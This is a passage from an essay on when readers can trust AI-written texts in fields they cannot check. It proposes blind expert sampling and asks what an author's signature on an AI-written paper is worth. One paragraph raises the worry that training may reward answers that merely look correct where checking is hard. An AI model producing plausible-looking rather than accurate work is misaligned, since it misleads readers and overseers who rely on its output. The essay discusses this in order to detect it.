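Some philosophers would abandon the problem altogether. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later challenge to Goldman and his successors, agrees that novices have very little hope of settling a dispute between experts by studying the issue themselves. But it does not accept that the solution is to judge the experts instead.

### From checkable fields to unfamiliar ones

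Readers who trust an AI system on an unfamiliar subject often rely on an argument that they don't spell out:

1. The system is reliable where people can check its answers.
2. This field is similar to those fields in the respects that matter.
3. So the system is reliable in this field.

The first premise may be true of one kind of text but not another. A programmer who has asked a model hundreds of short questions and found the answers good has learned little about how good its 60-page reports are. A reader could not have predicted from good short answers how many papers failed on integrity in *Into the Unknown*.

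Much supports the second premise. The same model answers in every field, and it needs many of the same skills in each, such as arithmetic, statistics and careful reading. People reason this way about each other. In one of Nguyen's examples, the narrator tends to misjudge what is racially insensitive, so he or she defers on this to a friend who has shown good moral judgment in matters the narrator can assess. Nguyen finds this reasonable, but notes that it assumes the parts of morality are not isolated from each other.

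It also matters whether the developer can check answers that the reader cannot. A chemist cannot check a paper on economics, but a developer can hire economists to grade a model's answers during training. If the model had similar training in both subjects, its good answers in chemistry are fair evidence about its economics, because the reader's unfamiliarity with a field doesn't affect how the developer trained the model.

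The premise is much weaker when even specialists find the answers hard to check, because training may then reward answers that merely look correct, as Greenblatt suspects. The system became reliable in other fields because people could check its answers there, so its record in those fields is weak evidence about fields where they can't. Similarly, a teacher who marks only the odd-numbered exercises may see perfect work from a student who has stopped doing the even-numbered ones carefully, and marking more odd-numbered exercises would not reveal the problem.

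Two results described earlier fit this worry. In a small sample from Kosmos's reports, interpretations held up less often than statements based on data analysis. AI reviewers are also better at finding faults than at judging originality. Neither result confirms the worry, because interpretation and judging originality may be harder for people as well as for models. But both show that a single system's reliability can vary a lot between tasks, even within one report.

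If an AI gives good answers in fields where they can be checked, it is reasonable to give some trust to its calculation in an unfamiliar branch of physics, where physicists can compare the result with a known one. But those answers are poor evidence that it can judge whether a line of research in that branch is worth ten years of work.

The best way to test the second premise is with evidence from the unfamiliar field itself. Someone other than the developer could draw a random sample of the system's texts in that field, mix them with human-written ones, and have domain experts check them all without knowing which are which. The sample would have to come from the same version of the system and the same kind of task that the reader cares about.

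Suppose the experts in such a test find no serious error in 30 AI-written texts. If 10 percent of the system's texts had serious errors, perfect checkers would still get a clean sample of 30 about 4 percent of the time, so the result makes error rates above 10 percent unlikely but gives little information about lower ones. If the experts catch only half of the faulty texts, the same result makes only rates above about 20 percent unlikely. The organisers could estimate what share of errors the experts miss by planting a few known errors in the texts.

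Repeating the test in several fields would show whether accuracy falls as checking gets harder. If experts rated the texts equally highly in every field, that would strongly support the second premise. If experts' ratings fell as checking got harder but outsiders' ratings did not, that would suggest that training had improved the texts' appearance more than their accuracy.

### What a signature is worth

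Most AI-written papers reach readers under a person's name. Readers normally take a scientist's signature to mean that the scientist has checked the work and believes it, but the signature can't mean this if the signer cannot judge the text.

Suppose a competent scientist would sign 95 percent of sound drafts and 40 percent of faulty ones. The signature multiplies the odds that the paper is sound by about 2.4, so a reader's confidence rises from 50 to about 70 percent. A signer who can't tell sound drafts from faulty ones might sign 95 percent of both. That signature leaves the reader's confidence at 50 percent, because the signer is only passing on what the model wrote.

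The second signature can still be useful if the signer has done more than read the paper. A signer might have chosen the system for its record on similar work, or paid a specialist to go through the draft. Such a signer is like the person in Coady's example who can't forecast the weather but can pick a forecaster. A signer can also vouch for facts that take no expertise to check, such as that the agent's files exist and that the paper came from its only run rather than the best of fifty. People with a reputation to lose have more reason to take such steps.

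Competent signers make mistakes too, as Hsu apparently did with his paper on quantum mechanics. Schwartz also vouches for the paper he supervised, but he published an account of the faults he found in the draft and how he found them. An outsider can't verify the physics, but can see that he tested the draft in several ways and caught serious errors, which is better evidence than his name alone.

Putting one's name to a paper also takes little effort now. At the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), the number of single-author papers grew 13-fold in one year. TMLR responded with annual quotas, and how much of the quota a paper uses depends on how many authors it has. Authors who can submit only a few papers have a reason to choose their best, though a quota can't show that any particular paper is right.

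In September 2026 Nihar Shah, a computer scientist who studies peer review, ran an experiment at TMLR in which authors were asked about their own submissions. It covered ten papers, too few to show how common any problem is across a journal. But questioning authors tests whether the person who vouches for a paper understands it, which a signature doesn't show.

An author who cannot explain why the paper uses a particular method has probably not checked whether the method was suitable. Their signature then adds little reason to trust the paper, though the paper may still be correct. An author who answers such questions well has shown some understanding, but may have learned the answers from the model that wrote the paper, including its mistakes.

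An outsider who questions an author will have difficulty judging technical answers, so it helps to ask what the author did instead of why the result is true. Outsiders can often understand the answer to "Which of these results did you check yourself, and how?" The author may have rerun the analysis from the raw data, which someone else can repeat. If the author's check was to ask the model whether it was sure, the author's signature adds no assurance beyond the model's answer.
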